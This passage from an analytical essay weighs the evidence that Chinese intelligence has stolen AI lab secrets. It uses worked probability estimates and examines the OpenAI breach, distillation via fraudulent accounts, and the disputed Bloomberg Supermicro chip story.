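5. Outsiders would recognise the resemblance.

The first condition fails if spies took only part of the method. Researchers told Harris and Harris that one expert could explain some of the most valuable ideas to another in ten minutes, and a model built with one of those ideas needn't look like anyone else's. The second condition can also fail. The Stasi collected almost 190,000 items of scientific and technical information, yet East German industry remained far less productive than West Germany's.

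Suppose, with invented numbers, that a thief has a 70% chance of being able to build a model from what it took, then a 50% chance of finishing in time, a 50% chance of releasing the model, and a 50% chance that outsiders would recognise it as a copy. A theft would then lead to a visible copy about 9% of the time. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that a theft had happened, and then saw no copy, should lower that estimate to about 48%.

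A model's resemblance to another also doesn't prove that someone stole a file. In testimony to a House committee, Mahmood (2026) notes that DeepSeek's V3 model often identifies itself as ChatGPT and attributes this to distillation.

The official's argument does count somewhat against the boldest claims. If China were getting "nightly downloads" of all American AI research and code, as Andreessen assumed, and passing them to its companies, those companies would have much less reason to collect Claude's answers through thousands of fraudulent accounts. Chinese spies might be keeping the files from the companies, but Harris and Harris assume they share them.

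### "They can, so they have"

The opposite argument is that China must already have stolen the labs' secrets, because it wants them and has the means to steal them. Both premises are fairly sound. Stan (2026) reports in *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* that the hackers posed as a former White House official and an Anthropic employee to steal AI policy experts' passwords. In testimony on Chinese hacking, Joseph Lin (2026) quotes the FBI's former director as saying that China's hackers would outnumber the bureau's cyber staff by at least 50 to 1, even if all of those staff worked only on China.

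Greg Allen of CSIS makes a better version of the argument. He told *Time* that criminal gangs had already hacked their way to Nvidia's intellectual property and that China's intelligence services were far more capable. This is good evidence that a determined state could succeed.

Whether China has already penetrated the labs also depends on how often it has tried. If each serious attempt has a 10% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 65% after ten attempts and 96% after thirty. The attempts may not be independent, though, since a defence that stops a method once will often stop it again. Nobody outside the intelligence services knows how many attempts there have been. Aschenbrenner himself wrote in 2024 that China probably hadn't yet grasped how important AI was and so wasn't making its most extreme efforts.

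The argument is also much better at showing that spies have got into at least one lab than that they have got into all of them, which is what Harris and Harris claim. If there are five labs and each independently has a 70% chance of having a spy, the chance that at least one has a spy is over 99%, but the chance that all five do is only 17%.

Capable intelligence services also fail at things they badly want to do. Xu Yanjun had the resources of China's Ministry of State Security and still ended up in an American prison.

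Motive and ability are good reasons to start with a fairly high estimate that the labs have been penetrated, but they should be counted only once. Andreessen wrote that getting into the labs would be "trivially easy" and then assumed that China had done it. His claim is no reason to raise an estimate that already accounts for China's abilities.

### Two anonymous reports

Anonymous claims about hacking sometimes turn out to be true. Two unnamed people told *The New York Times* about the 2023 breach at OpenAI. The company's spokesperson acknowledged the incident but disputed Aschenbrenner's description of its security. The acknowledgment confirmed the breach, but not the executives' belief that the hacker had no ties to a government.

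A much bigger claim has never been confirmed. In October 2018 *Bloomberg Businessweek*, citing 17 unnamed people, reported that Chinese operatives had hidden tiny chips in Supermicro servers and that the compromised servers had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied the story in detail, and the US Department of Homeland Security said it had no reason to doubt them. An outside firm hired by Supermicro found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a longer version in 2021, but nobody has publicly produced one of the chips.

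Joe FitzPatrick, a hardware specialist quoted in the 2018 article, said afterwards that he had told the reporter how such an implant could work in theory, and was uneasy to see so much of his explanation presented as what had happened. The article drew on seventeen sources, but readers couldn't tell how many had seen a chip and how many had heard about one.

The failure to find the chips counts heavily against the story, because many companies owned the servers and had good reason to look inside them. A spy who steals an idea or copies a file from an AI lab may leave nothing to find, so the lack of confirmation is weaker evidence against the claims about the labs.
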